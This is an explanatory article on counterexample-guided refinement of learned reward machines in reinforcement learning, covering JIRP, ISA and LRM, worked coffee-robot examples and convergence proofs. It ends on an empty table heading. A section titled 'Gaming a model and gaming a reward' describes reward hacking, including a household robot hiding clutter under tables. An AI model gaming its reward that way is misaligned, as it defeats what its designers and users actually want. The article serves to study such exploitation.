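# Counterexample-guided refinement of learned reward machines, and when it stops an agent from exploiting their errors

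## Reward machines and how an agent can exploit a learned one

Counterexample-guided refinement of reward machines is a technique in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent infers a reward machine, a small model of its task, from the rewards it has seen. It uses this model to train its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. If the rewards in a later episode differ from the model's predictions, the agent keeps that episode as a counterexample and infers a new model that fits it.

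Inferred models contain mistakes, and an agent that trains on such a model may learn to exploit a mistake by behaving in a way that scores well in the model but earns little in the task. Exploitation exposes some of these errors, because the agent tries to collect a reward and doesn't receive it. Whether it exposes a given error depends on where the rewards come from.

### The coffee task

A robot moves one cell at a time around a floor plan drawn as a grid. Two cells have coffee machines and one is the office. The robot earns a reward of 1 the first time it brings coffee to the office, and 0 at every other step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly harder version as its running example, with decorations that break if the robot steps on them, ending the episode without reward. Later papers reuse the same grid.

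Reinforcement learning usually treats an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The reward in the coffee task violates this condition. A robot that steps from the corridor into the office receives a reward of 1 if it picked up coffee ten steps earlier and 0 if it didn't, even though the state and action are the same in both cases. A reward that depends on history in this way is called non-Markovian.

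Most of the history is irrelevant to the reward, though, which depends on the coffee and the office but not on the route. A labelling function gives each step a label, which is the set of high-level events that occurred in that step. In the coffee task the label is {coffee}, {office} or, for most steps, the empty set {}. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a short successful run, in which the robot starts next to a coffee machine, moves left onto it, moves back, and then goes down twice into the office. The four moves produce the labels {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} and the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. A trace is a label sequence together with the rewards observed along it.

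### What a reward machine is

A reward machine reads labels one at a time and outputs a reward for each. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of states V, an initial state, a transition function δ that gives the next machine state for each state and label, and an output function σ that gives a number for each state and label. (Toro Icarte and colleagues also allow a more general kind, which outputs a whole reward function at each step. The version with plain numbers is enough for the coffee task.) Three states suffice here:

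| Machine state | On {coffee} | On {office} | On {} |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0, no coffee yet (initial) | go to v1, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| v1, carrying coffee | stay, reward 0 | go to v2, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| v2, coffee delivered | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

On the trace above, the machine moves from v0 to v1 at the first label, stays there through two empty labels, and outputs 1 as it moves to v2.

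A reward machine's state acts as a memory of fixed size, which limits the rewards it can express. One state is enough for any Markovian reward. With more states, a machine can express any reward that depends on history only through a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns that finite-state machines can recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine cannot count without limit, so its reward cannot depend on how many times the robot has ever entered a cell.

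The memory restores the Markov property. Suppose the agent keeps track of the pair (s, v), where s is the environment state and v the machine state. If it takes action a and lands in s′, the machine reads the label L(s, a, s′) and moves too. The product of environment and machine is the decision process over these pairs, with transition probabilities p′ and rewards R′:

p′((s, v), a, (s′, v′)) = p(s, a, s′) if v′ = δ(v, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

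R′((s, v), a, (s′, v′)) = σ(v, L(s, a, s′))

Entering the office from a given cell now gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in v1 and 0 if it is in v0. These are different states of the product, so the reward depends only on the current step. However, the product has a larger state space. For example, a grid of 9 by 12 cells has 108 states, and its product with the coffee machine has at most 324. Xu and colleagues show that any policy has the same expected reward in the product as in the original environment. Standard methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state, therefore work on the product without modification.

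All of this assumes that the reward machine is correct. Pairing the environment with an incorrect machine still produces a well-formed decision process with an optimal policy, but for a different task from the one intended.

### Why agents learn machines, and why traces leave them open

Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that since somebody has to program the reward function, that person might as well show the agent its structure. Xu and colleagues doubt that this is often realistic in practice. The relationships between the parts of a task are often implicit, and someone who knows the reward function may still find it hard to write down as a machine. Their example is a car that has to drive from A to B. It must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads, and must not stop at all on priority roads. After a set period, say 100 time units, it receives 1 if it reached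 B and obeyed the rules, and otherwise 0. A person can judge such a drive without drawing the states "on a priority road", "on an ordinary road", "stopped" and "in violation", but the learner has to find those distinctions from labels and a single reward at the end. Parac and colleagues give another reason to learn the machine, which is that it reduces the engineering work for each new task.

The trouble is that a finite set of traces never settles which machine is right. Take the robot after its one success, with coffee followed by office and a reward of 1 at the end. The three-state machine in the table agrees with this trace. So do two others:

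- The *any-visit machine* has a single state and outputs 1 for every {office} label, coffee or no coffee.
- The *coffee-first machine* matches the table except that an office visit in v0 leads to a dead end, from which no reward ever follows.

Infinitely many other reward machines fit the same records, because a machine can always have extra states that it reaches only on sequences longer than any the agent has recorded. The same is true of regular languages, the sets of words that finite-state machines recognise. According to a lecture page from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many regular languages match any finite set of answers about whether individual words belong to the language.

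So the learner needs a rule for choosing among the machines that agree with the stored traces. A common rule, minimal inference, picks one with the fewest states. Xu and colleagues defend it as a form of Occam's razor. After the robot's first success, the rule selects the any-visit machine, which is wrong even though it is simple and consistent with all the evidence.

More traces would help, but they come from the agent's own behaviour. Parac and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a given machine produces traces that cluster around near-optimal paths. The agent may repeatedly reach the goal along one route and never record the failures and incomplete attempts from which the learner could identify the intermediate states.

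Two reward machines can differ and both be correct, because some label sequences never occur. For example, no cell in the grid holds both a coffee machine and the office, so a machine can output anything for the label {coffee, office} and still be correct. A label sequence is attainable if the environment can produce it with positive probability, and a true machine is one that gives the correct reward on every attainable sequence. A task usually has several true machines. In one run of the car experiment, Xu and colleagues' learner ended with a machine that looked different from the one they had drawn by hand, but the two agreed on all attainable sequences, so the learned machine was also a true machine.

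### Overpaying, underpaying and exploitation

The machine that the learner currently uses is its hypothesis machine. It makes an overpaying error when it predicts more reward for a label sequence than the task gives, and an underpaying error when it predicts less. The two wrong machines above supply an instance of each. The table gives total rewards and omits empty labels:

| Label sequence | Task gives | Any-visit machine predicts | Coffee-first machine predicts |
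|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| office, coffee, office | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| coffee, office, office | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The any-visit machine gives too much reward to a robot that walks into the office without coffee. The coffee-first machine gives too little to one that passes through the office on its way to the coffee. A reward machine can also give the right total at the wrong time, for example at the coffee machine instead of at the office. That still counts as one of the two errors, because the sequence that stops at the coffee machine is itself a label sequence, and it gets too much reward.

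Exploitation is behaviour for which the hypothesis machine predicts a high reward only because the machine is wrong. Papers in this field also use "exploit" to mean making good use of a machine's structure, as in the title of *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020). The best plan under the any-visit machine is to ignore the coffee, go straight to the office and keep stepping in and out of it, for a predicted reward of 1 per visit. A robot that carries out this plan receives 0 on its first arrival instead of the predicted 1, so the trace of that episode is a counterexample.

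The robot cannot exploit the coffee-first machine. The machine makes the robot avoid the office until it has coffee, taking a longer route if necessary. The robot then delivers the coffee and receives the reward the machine predicted.

An error that makes the machine predict too much reward for some behaviour need not lead to exploitation either. The agent exploits it only if the machine predicts more reward for that behaviour than for anything else the agent could do. *Inverse* reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrated behaviour, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) applies it to a coffee grid where delivering strong coffee to the office is worth 2 and weak coffee 1. The learned machine had one wrong transition: if the agent stepped on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the machine moved to the state for carrying weak coffee.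 Assuming that a broken decoration forfeits the reward, as in the original task, the machine then predicts 1 for a delivery that earns nothing. But delivering strong coffee without stepping on a decoration earns 2, so the best policy under the wrong machine is also the best policy in the task.

### Gaming a model and gaming a reward

This kind of exploitation resembles the better-known problem of reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward as specified but defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them involving reward hacking, from the work of more than 100 researchers. One of its illustrations is a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The designer wants a tidy house, but the robot can earn just as much reward by pushing things under tables or into the wrong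 cabinets.

In the coffee task, the reward is sound but the agent's model of it is wrong, so the environment gives a reward of 0 for the empty-handed visit no matter what the any-visit machine predicts. In the clutter case, the reward itself is wrong. An agent could infer a reward machine from the clutter robot's traces, predict every reward correctly, and still hide the laundry under the table. No trace would ever contradict its machine. Refinement can only move a model towards the rewards the agent receives, so it helps only if those are ground-truth rewards, which reflect what the task is meant to reward, and not a proxy.

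### Where the method comes from

Repairing a model with counterexamples is older than reward machines and has roots in both learning theory and verification. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The University of Oxford's lecture notes, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, explain that a membership query asks about one particular word, while an equivalence query asks whether the learner's current machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher must return a word on which it errs. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives an example from poker in which the learner proposes that one hand beats another whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks, which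 the rule wrongly counts as a win, or with a queen-high hand that beats a jack-high one, which the rule wrongly rejects. In a reward machine, these errors correspond to giving too much reward and too little. The coffee robot has no teacher to pick out its mistakes and learns only from the episodes it happens to run.

The phrase "counterexample-guided" comes from verification, where engineers try to prove that a program or circuit behaves correctly on every possible run. Real designs have too many states to check one by one. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues proposed checking a coarse model that lumps states together and so allows more behaviour than the real system. If the property holds in the coarse model, it holds in the system. If it fails, the checker produces a run that violates it, and the method tests whether the real system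 could produce that run. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits one of the lumped states to remove it and checks again. Their example is a traffic light whose model merges green and yellow into "go", so the model can stay on "go" forever, which the real light cannot. The robot's walk to the office under the any-visit machine resembles such a spurious run, because it succeeds in the model but not in the real system, and only because the model lumps together "has coffee" and "has no coffee".

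Several projects applied the idea to reinforcement learning at about the same time, starting in 2019, a year after reward machines first appeared. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced ISA, which learns a new automaton when the current one is wrong about, for instance, whether an episode has reached its goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) combined several reinforcement learners with automata learning, and *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) used active inference in the tradition of L*. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, JIRP, works on reward machines directly and infers a new one whenever the observed rewards differ from the predicted ones.

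## How the loop finds an error and infers a new machine

In JIRP, short for joint inference of reward machines and policies, the policy consists of q-functions, one for each state of the hypothesis machine. In the coffee task a q-function is a table with an estimate of future reward for every cell and every move, so a robot with a three-state machine keeps three tables. Xu and colleagues give the basic algorithm in nine lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

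1. Start with some hypothesis machine, one table for each of its states, and an empty sample.
2. Run an episode. At each step the machine's current state determines which table to use, and the robot takes the move with the highest entry or, now and then, a random one. It updates its tables as it goes and records the labels and rewards as a trace.
3. Feed the labels to the hypothesis machine and compare its output with the recorded rewards.
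4. If they agree at every step, discard the trace and return to step 2 with the same machine.
5. If they differ anywhere, add the trace to the sample.
6. Infer a new machine, with as few states as possible, that reproduces every trace in the sample.
7. Reset the tables and return to step 2.

The comparison is exact, so a single reward that is off by any amount makes the whole episode a counterexample. Exact comparison only works if the same label sequence always earns the same rewards. For rewards that vary at random, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) instead requires agreement within a tolerance.

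Because of step 4, the sample contains only traces that contradicted some earlier machine. A robot may walk into the office without coffee a hundred times under a machine that correctly predicts 0, and none of those walks enters the sample. If the next machine wrongly predicts 1 for such a walk, no trace in the sample contradicts that prediction, and the robot has to make the walk again to expose the error.

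### Inferring the smallest machine

Starting with k = 1, the learner writes a formula in propositional logic that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states reproduces the whole sample. It then runs a SAT solver, a program that searches for such solutions. If there is no solution, the learner increases k by one and tries again. The first solution found gives the transitions and outputs of a smallest machine consistent with the sample.

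This search becomes slow on large problems (the next section covers this), so Xu and colleagues ran their experiments with a faster method, RPNI-RM. It turns the sample into a tree in which each prefix of a trace has its own state. Then it merges pairs of states, undoing any merge that makes the machine contradict the sample. For the single trace coffee, office with rewards 0, 1, the tree is a row of three states. All three can merge into one, which gives the any-visit machine.

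When no more merges are possible, some states may still lack a transition for some label. RPNI-RM sends these missing transitions to a sink state, whose output is fixed but arbitrary. The machine fits the sample, but it may not be the smallest one that does, and JIRP's convergence guarantee doesn't extend to it.

### Three ways a wrong machine misleads the policy

Suppose the robot takes action a in cell s and lands in s′, and the label of that step would take the machine from state v to v′. The update is the usual one from Q-learning, with learning rate α and discount factor γ:

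q^v(s, a) ← q^v(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ q^v′(s′, a′) − q^v(s, a) ]

The robot applies this rule for every machine state v, including states the machine isn't in. When the robot enters the office empty-handed, it can also learn what the same move would be worth with coffee, because the machine supplies a reward for that case. This method, QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), was designed for machines that are known to be correct. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), which adapts JIRP to labels the agent only partly understands, keeps the same rule.

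For the machine's current state, JIRP sets the reward r to the reward the robot has just observed, and for every other state it uses the hypothesis machine's prediction. If that prediction is too high, the robot's tables will include rewards that the environment never gave.

Observed rewards can mislead too, if one machine state covers situations that the task treats differently. Under the any-visit machine, the robot uses the same table whether or not it is carrying coffee. Entering the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without, so the table entry drifts towards an average of the two. The robot then overrates the empty-handed visit and underrates the delivery.

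Shaping bonuses are a third route. JIRP doesn't use them, but ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, can. ISA learns a subgoal automaton, a close relative of the reward machine with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure. The bonus for moving from automaton state u to u′ is

F(u, u′) = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), where Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, accepting state)

Here |U| is the number of states and d is the number of transitions that remain until the accepting state. The correct automaton for the coffee task has four states. If d follows the longest path without loops, picking up coffee raises Φ from 2 to 3, and with γ = 0.99 it earns a bonus of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. An incorrect automaton gives such bonuses for steps that bring the robot no closer to the goal. These misplaced bonuses change what the robot tries while it is learning, but they do not change which policy is best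 under the automaton, which follows from a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell on bonuses of this form.

### Four counterexamples in the coffee task

The effect of these errors is easiest to follow with a robot that trains only on its machine's own rewards. ISA trains this way when it uses QRM. The reward in every update is 1 if the automaton enters the accepting state and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reward the environment gave.

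Suppose the episode continues after the delivery, so the robot can keep looking for reward. All machines ignore empty labels, and each trace stops at its first wrong reward. If several machines of the smallest size fit the sample, the learner chooses one that stays in the same state and outputs 0 wherever the sample leaves the choice open. The learner starts with a one-state machine that always outputs 0.

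| New counterexample | Observed rewards | States in new machine | What the new machine rewards | Best plan under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | 1 | every office visit | go straight to the office and keep re-entering it |
| office | 0 | 2 | every office visit after the first coffee | fetch one coffee, then keep re-entering the office |
| coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | one office visit per coffee | deliver coffee over and over |
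| coffee, office, coffee, office | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | the first delivery only | deliver once |

The robot makes its first delivery by chance, because its first machine gives it no goal. Minimal inference then produces the any-visit machine, and the robot's first empty-handed visit to the office is the second counterexample.

The label {office} has now earned a reward of 1 in one trace and 0 in another, and a machine with one state cannot reproduce both. The new machine needs a start state, where {office} gives a reward of 0, and a second state, reached after coffee, where it gives 1. No trace shows what happens after a delivery, so the tie rule keeps the machine in the second state. We call this the one-coffee machine. If the robot can step out of the office and back in every two moves, and γ is 0.9, the predicted value of entering with coffee is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3. The true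 value is 1. The robot receives 0 on its second visit instead of the predicted 1, which refutes the machine.

The learner can account for the third counterexample without adding a state, by having a delivery return the machine to the start state, where an office visit gives a reward of 0. In this refill machine, delivering each new cup of coffee gives another reward. If the coffee machine is three moves from the office, as in the short run described earlier, a round trip takes six moves, and the predicted value of a delivery is 1/(1 − 0.9⁶), or about 2.1. So the robot fetches and delivers a second coffee, but gets no reward for it.

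That last trace rules out every two-state machine. After the first delivery, the machine must be in a state from which going to the office earns a reward of 0, and so does getting a second coffee and then going to the office. This can't be the start state, where getting coffee and then going to the office earns 1, or the carrying state, where going to the office earns 1 immediately. With a third state, the tie rule selects the correct machine from the first section.

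It does so only thanks to the tie rule. The four traces leave several transitions open, and other three-state machines fit them equally well:

- An empty-handed office visit may lead from the start to the state in which nothing pays. This is the coffee-first machine.
- A coffee after the delivery may lead back to the start. The machine then predicts a second reward for the sequence coffee, office, coffee, coffee, office.
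- A second coffee picked up before the delivery may have any output and lead anywhere. RPNI-RM would send it to the sink. If the sink outputs 0, touching a second coffee machine forfeits the delivery, and if it outputs 1, the robot can collect reward forever by doing nothing.

### The same chain under JIRP's own update rule

JIRP trains the current state's table on observed rewards, which weakens these shortcuts, especially in small machines. The any-visit machine has only one state, so JIRP has no other states to update from predictions, and the machine's false reward never enters the table. JIRP uses the machine's output only when comparing it with the trace at the end of the episode. After the reset in step 7, the robot has no particular reason to go to the office, so it refutes the any-visit machine by wandering in empty-handed, not by exploiting the false reward.

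Under the one-coffee machine, the agent again learns to exploit an error. Suppose the robot crosses the office before it has found coffee. The start state's table is updated with the observed reward of 0, but the carrying state's table is updated with the predicted reward of 1 plus the discounted value of staying in that state. After enough crossings, the carrying state's table can favour repeated office visits before the robot has ever picked up coffee. When the robot does pick one up, it follows that table into the office, collects a real reward of 1, steps out, steps back in and observes 0. That 0 slightly lowers the table's value for re-entering the office and makes the episode a counterexample.

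The refill machine combines predicted rewards with blending. The robot is in the carrying state for both its first delivery, which gives a reward of 1, and its second, which gives 0, so both rewards go into the same entry. Each empty-handed office visit adds another predicted 1. The robot values a second coffee run less than it would if it were trained only on the machine, but it still assigns the run some value.

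### Batches and transferred values

Inferring a machine after every counterexample can take a lot of computation. The optimised version of JIRP therefore collects counterexamples and infers a new machine only every N episodes, provided there is at least one new counterexample. After finding a counterexample, the robot keeps training on the refuted machine until the next inference, but it also gathers more varied traces, so one inference can correct several errors at once. For example, if the robot records both an empty-handed visit and a delivery followed by a second visit while training on the any-visit machine, the next machine is the refill machine, and the robot never trains on the one-coffee machine.

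The optimised version also keeps some of the old tables. A state v in the old machine and a state v̂ in the new one are equivalent if the machines, started from those states, output the same rewards on every label sequence. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent states have the same optimal values, so JIRP copies the old state's table to the new state instead of resetting it.

In the coffee chain this happens once. From the carrying state of the one-coffee machine, every office visit earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any. The same is true of the only state of the any-visit machine, so the robot starts its new carrying table with what it learned under that machine. This helps insofar as it teaches the route to the office. At the next two refinements, no old state is equivalent to a new one, so the robot starts learning again from scratch.

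Furelos-Blanco and colleagues considered and rejected this kind of transfer for ISA. They argue that a table in QRM guides the agent toward whichever subgoal looks best from a given cell, so two states that produce the same rewards may still call for different behaviour, and transfer should depend on the subgoals. Their objection is weaker against the strict definition above, which requires agreement on all label sequences, than against the version they describe, which requires agreement only on the stored counterexamples. Without transfer, though, an agent using ISA with QRM forgets everything at each refinement. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* introduced the shaping bonuses partly to lessen the effect of this loss.

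### JIRP's three case studies

Xu and colleagues tested the optimised version on the car task from the previous section, on four office tasks and on four tasks in a grid modelled on the game Minecraft. The office tasks range from delivering a single coffee to delivering one to the office and then another to the front desk. In the Minecraft tasks, the agent gathers materials and uses tools in a set order, for example to build a bridge. In both grids, the agent slips to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.05 for each side.

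There were two baselines. One was Q-learning with an extra yes-or-no entry for each label, which records whether that label has occurred so far. The other was hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one controller chooses which label to aim for next and neural networks choose the moves. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Scenario | Steps per episode | N | JIRP reaches an optimal policy within | Baselines |
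|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 | 100 | 100,000 steps | near zero after up to 2,000,000 steps |
| Office | 1,000 | 30 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 | 30 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

The settings limit how many machines JIRP could have inferred. If episodes run to their full length, a batch in the office scenario takes 30,000 steps, so JIRP needed at most five inferences to reach the optimal policy. The same calculation gives at most ten for the car scenario and 33 for Minecraft. A few batches of counterexamples were enough even with RPNI-RM, which is not guaranteed to converge.

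The comparison with the baselines is less informative. Q-learning with a record of which labels have occurred cannot represent the correct policy, however long it trains, because the car has to stop exactly once at certain intersections and the record doesn't capture the order or number of labels. Xu and colleagues state on their conference poster that JIRP can improve sampling efficiency by a factor of at least 20, which is the ratio between the two million and 100,000 steps in the car scenario. None of the comparisons includes an agent that has the correct machine from the start, so they don't show how much time JIRP loses on wrong machines.

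### ISA: checking how the episode ends

ISA's experiments do include that comparison. ISA also detects errors differently, because it never looks at the size of a reward. After every step it checks the automaton's state against the status of the episode, and it reports a counterexample in three cases:

- The agent has reached the goal, but the automaton isn't in the accepting state.
- The agent has hit a dead end, such as a broken decoration, but the automaton isn't in the rejecting state.
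- The episode is still going on, but the automaton is in the accepting or the rejecting state.

If the automaton accepts any office visit, a robot that enters without coffee meets the third condition. ISA then ends the episode immediately and skips the value update for that step. It passes all stored counterexamples to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. If ILASP can't find an automaton that fits them with the current number of states, ISA adds a state and tries again. ISA learns its first automaton only after the agent has reached the goal once, because in tasks with many dead ends it would otherwise keep relearning the ways to fail.

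This test suits tasks with a single reward at the end, and it requires the environment to signal when an episode has succeeded or failed. It is as strict as JIRP's test. Parac and colleagues, who work with noisy labels, instead relearn only when the machine's average error per episode since the last update exceeds a threshold.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran each task 20 times and allowed ILASP two hours for each inference. The table covers selected tasks from three environments: the office grid, a larger crafting grid, and a box of moving coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order. The times are totals for all inferences in a run, and the examples are the counterexamples used to infer the final automaton.

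| Task | States in smallest automaton | Counterexamples | of which goal / dead end / incomplete | Inference time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 8.7 | 2.4 / 3.0 / 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Coffee and mail | 6 | 29.0 | 3.9 / 9.3 / 15.8 | 18.9 |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | 6 | 54.9 | 1.6 / 15.2 / 38.1 | 163.2 |
| Make a plank | 3 | 4.4 | 1.4 / – / 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Get gold | 6 | 30.6 | 2.2 / – / 28.5 | 60.7 |
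| Make an axe | 7 | 46.6 | 3.3 / – / 43.3 | 2,990 |
| Get a gem | 8 | 116.8 | 1.2 / – / 115.6 | 6,179 |
| Red, green, blue, cyan balls | 5 | 61.4 | 11.7 / – / 49.6 | 111.8 |

The number of counterexamples stays fairly small, but inference time grows steeply with the size of the automaton. The last figures for the crafting grid are too low because the averages leave out runs in which ILASP timed out, as it did in 4 of the 20 runs for the axe and 9 for the gem.

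The breakdown by type also shows which errors the agent ran into. The crafting and ball tasks have no dead ends, so ISA leaves out the rejecting state. An incomplete trace can then be a counterexample only if the automaton reached the accepting state too early and so predicted a reward that didn't come. In the gem task, nearly all counterexamples were false predictions of this kind. About one in a hundred were goal traces, where the automaton missed a real success. The counts don't show how often the agent was pursuing the false reward and how often it triggered the error by accident.

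Agents that had to learn the automaton eventually performed almost as well as agents given a correct handcrafted one, except in tasks where ILASP timed out. They sometimes took longer to reach that performance, most visibly in the task of visiting A, B, C and D, where they had to relearn the automaton several times. In the office grid, agents with shaping bonuses explored more effectively and met their counterexamples earlier, which left them more episodes to train with a stable automaton.

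Each agent in the office grid trained on 50 randomly generated floor plans, which affects what the automaton can learn. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a floor plan where the robot must cross a coffee machine to reach the office. A robot that trains only on that plan learns an automaton in which reaching the office is enough to complete the task. No episode there can contradict the automaton, so the error shows up only when the robot moves to another floor plan.

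### LRM: predicting observations instead of rewards

In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) argue that predicting rewards correctly is the wrong standard for a learned machine when the agent sees only part of its environment. In their cookie task, three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The labels include "cookie eaten", so a one-state machine that outputs 1 for that label predicts every reward correctly, and JIRP would never find a counterexample to it. But it doesn't help the agent remember whether it has pressed the button or which room it has already found empty.

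Their method, LRM, therefore chooses a machine that narrows down what the agent can observe next. Let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that have followed label ℓ while the machine was in state u. LRM looks for the machine with the lowest sum of log |N(u, ℓ)| over all steps in its stored traces, subject to a maximum number of states. It first collects traces over 200,000 random steps and infers a machine from them. After that, whenever the next label is not in N(u, ℓ) for the current state and label, LRM adds the trace to its store and searches again. It adopts the new machine only if its sum is lower than the old one's, and the agent then learns its policy from scratch.

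LRM reached the optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in a task where a symbol shows the agent where to go. Established deep reinforcement learning methods with recurrent memory made little progress in either. Toro Icarte and colleagues also compared two ways of using the learned machine. The first treats the machine's state as memory and trains on observed rewards. The second, a form of QRM, also uses the machine's rewards. QRM learned faster, but it was less stable when LRM used the weaker of two search methods. They suggest that a poor machine harms QRM more because QRM relies more on the machine's structure. To limit this, their version of QRM doesn't update a machine state with an experience that the machine rules out in that state.

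LRM fills in the machine's rewards afterwards, as the average observed reward for each state and label. In the coffee task, this can leave a lasting error. Carrying coffee doesn't change which labels can come next, so a machine that tracks the coffee does no better on LRM's objective. Suppose one office visit in five is a first delivery. A machine that doesn't track the coffee then outputs 0.2 for every office visit, with or without coffee. A visit without coffee earns 0, which would be a counterexample for JIRP, but LRM keeps the machine because the visit produces no unexpected label. Adding the observed reward to the labels would fix this, because rewarded and unrewarded visits would then have different labels.

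## What the convergence proof guarantees and what it assumes

In the coffee task, JIRP corrected one error after another. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such corrections always end with a correct machine. Let |M| be the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. Suppose episodes last at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps. Then JIRP almost surely, meaning with probability 1, ends with a hypothesis machine that gives the same rewards as the true machine on all attainable label sequences, and its policy converges to an optimal one. This is a statement about the limit, as the number of episodes goes to infinity. It still holds if JIRP collects counterexamples in batches and transfers values between equivalent states.

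In the abstract of the 2019 version, Xu and colleagues state that the learner must be able to infer a minimal machine and that episodes must be long enough. They omit both conditions from the abstract of the 2020 conference version, but the theorem depends on them.

### Why the refinements come to an end

The first half of the proof shows that JIRP can change its machine only a finite number of times:

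1. The sample only grows. JIRP never discards a counterexample, and every counterexample is new, because the current machine fits all the traces already in the sample.
2. The true machine fits every sample, since it gives the correct reward on every trace the environment can produce.
3. The hypothesis machines never shrink. If a smaller machine fitted the enlarged sample, it would also have fitted the old one, and JIRP would have chosen it then.
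4. No machine comes back after a counterexample has refuted it, because every later machine has to reproduce that counterexample.
5. JIRP always picks a smallest machine that fits, and the true machine fits, so no hypothesis machine has more than |A| states. There are finitely many machines of that size, so at some point JIRP infers its last one.

The number of machines is finite only if their outputs come from a finite set, such as the rewards seen so far. For example, a machine with three states, three labels ({coffee}, {office} and {}) and two possible rewards (0 and 1) has nine entries, one for each pair of state and label. Each entry combines one of three next states with one of two rewards, which gives six options, so there are 6^9 = 10,077,696 candidate machines. This is an upper limit on the number of refinements and a poor guide to how many to expect, as the coffee robot needed four.

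### Why the last machine is correct

A machine that never changes again could still be wrong. Xu and colleagues show that if it disagrees with the true machine on any attainable label sequence, however long, the two also disagree on one that fits into an episode.

Xu and colleagues use a standard theorem about finite automata, which are finite-state machines that accept or reject words. If two automata with n₁ and n₂ states accept different sets of words, they differ on some word with at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols. Xu and colleagues turn each reward machine into an automaton that reads pairs of labels and rewards and accepts them if the machine would output those rewards. This automaton needs one more state than the reward machine, for rejection. They then combine it with an automaton that accepts only attainable label sequences. That second automaton can need 2^|M| states because different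 routes can produce the same labels, so it has to track every cell where the robot might be. Each combined automaton therefore has at most 2^|M| · (|A| + 1) states, and applying the n₁ + n₂ − 1 bound to two of them gives the episode length in the convergence theorem.

JIRP takes a random action with some fixed probability ε, so each of n available actions has a probability of at least ε/n at every step. Any attainable path that fits into an episode therefore has a positive probability, and over infinitely many episodes the agent almost surely takes it. The short disagreement would then be a counterexample and force another refinement, which contradicts the assumption that the machine was the last one. The last machine must therefore be correct. Once JIRP has learned it, JIRP runs ordinary Q-learning on the product of the environment and that machine, which is known to converge.

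### How long episodes have to be

The required episodes are far too long to be practical. The 9 by 12 office grid has 108 states, so episodes would need about 2^109 · (|A| + 1) steps, or about 2.6 × 10³³ with a three-state machine. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, by Corazza, Gavran and Neider, extends the same bound to noisy rewards.

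The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. In the short run described earlier, the robot starts one move from a coffee machine that is three moves from the office. The longest of the run's four counterexamples is coffee, office, coffee, office, which takes only ten steps.

A different argument gives a much smaller bound. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from the behaviour of an expert whose rewards they cannot see. They prove that histories of length |M| · u² are enough, where u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. Their proof cuts loops out of long histories, and the same method works for JIRP. Suppose a path ends in a disagreement between the hypothesis machine and the true machine. If the same combination of environment state and states of the two machines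 occurs twice along the path, we can cut everything in between. The shortened path is still possible and ends in the same disagreement. Once all loops are gone, no combination occurs twice, so the path has at most |M| · |A|² steps.

For the coffee task this comes to 108 × 9 = 972 steps, just within the 1,000 that Xu and colleagues allowed. A task with four machine states would need up to 1,728. The problem therefore doesn't require an exponential bound, which comes from the way the original proof tracks sets of cells.

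### What fails without each assumption

The proof also relies on several conditions that the formula doesn't show.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
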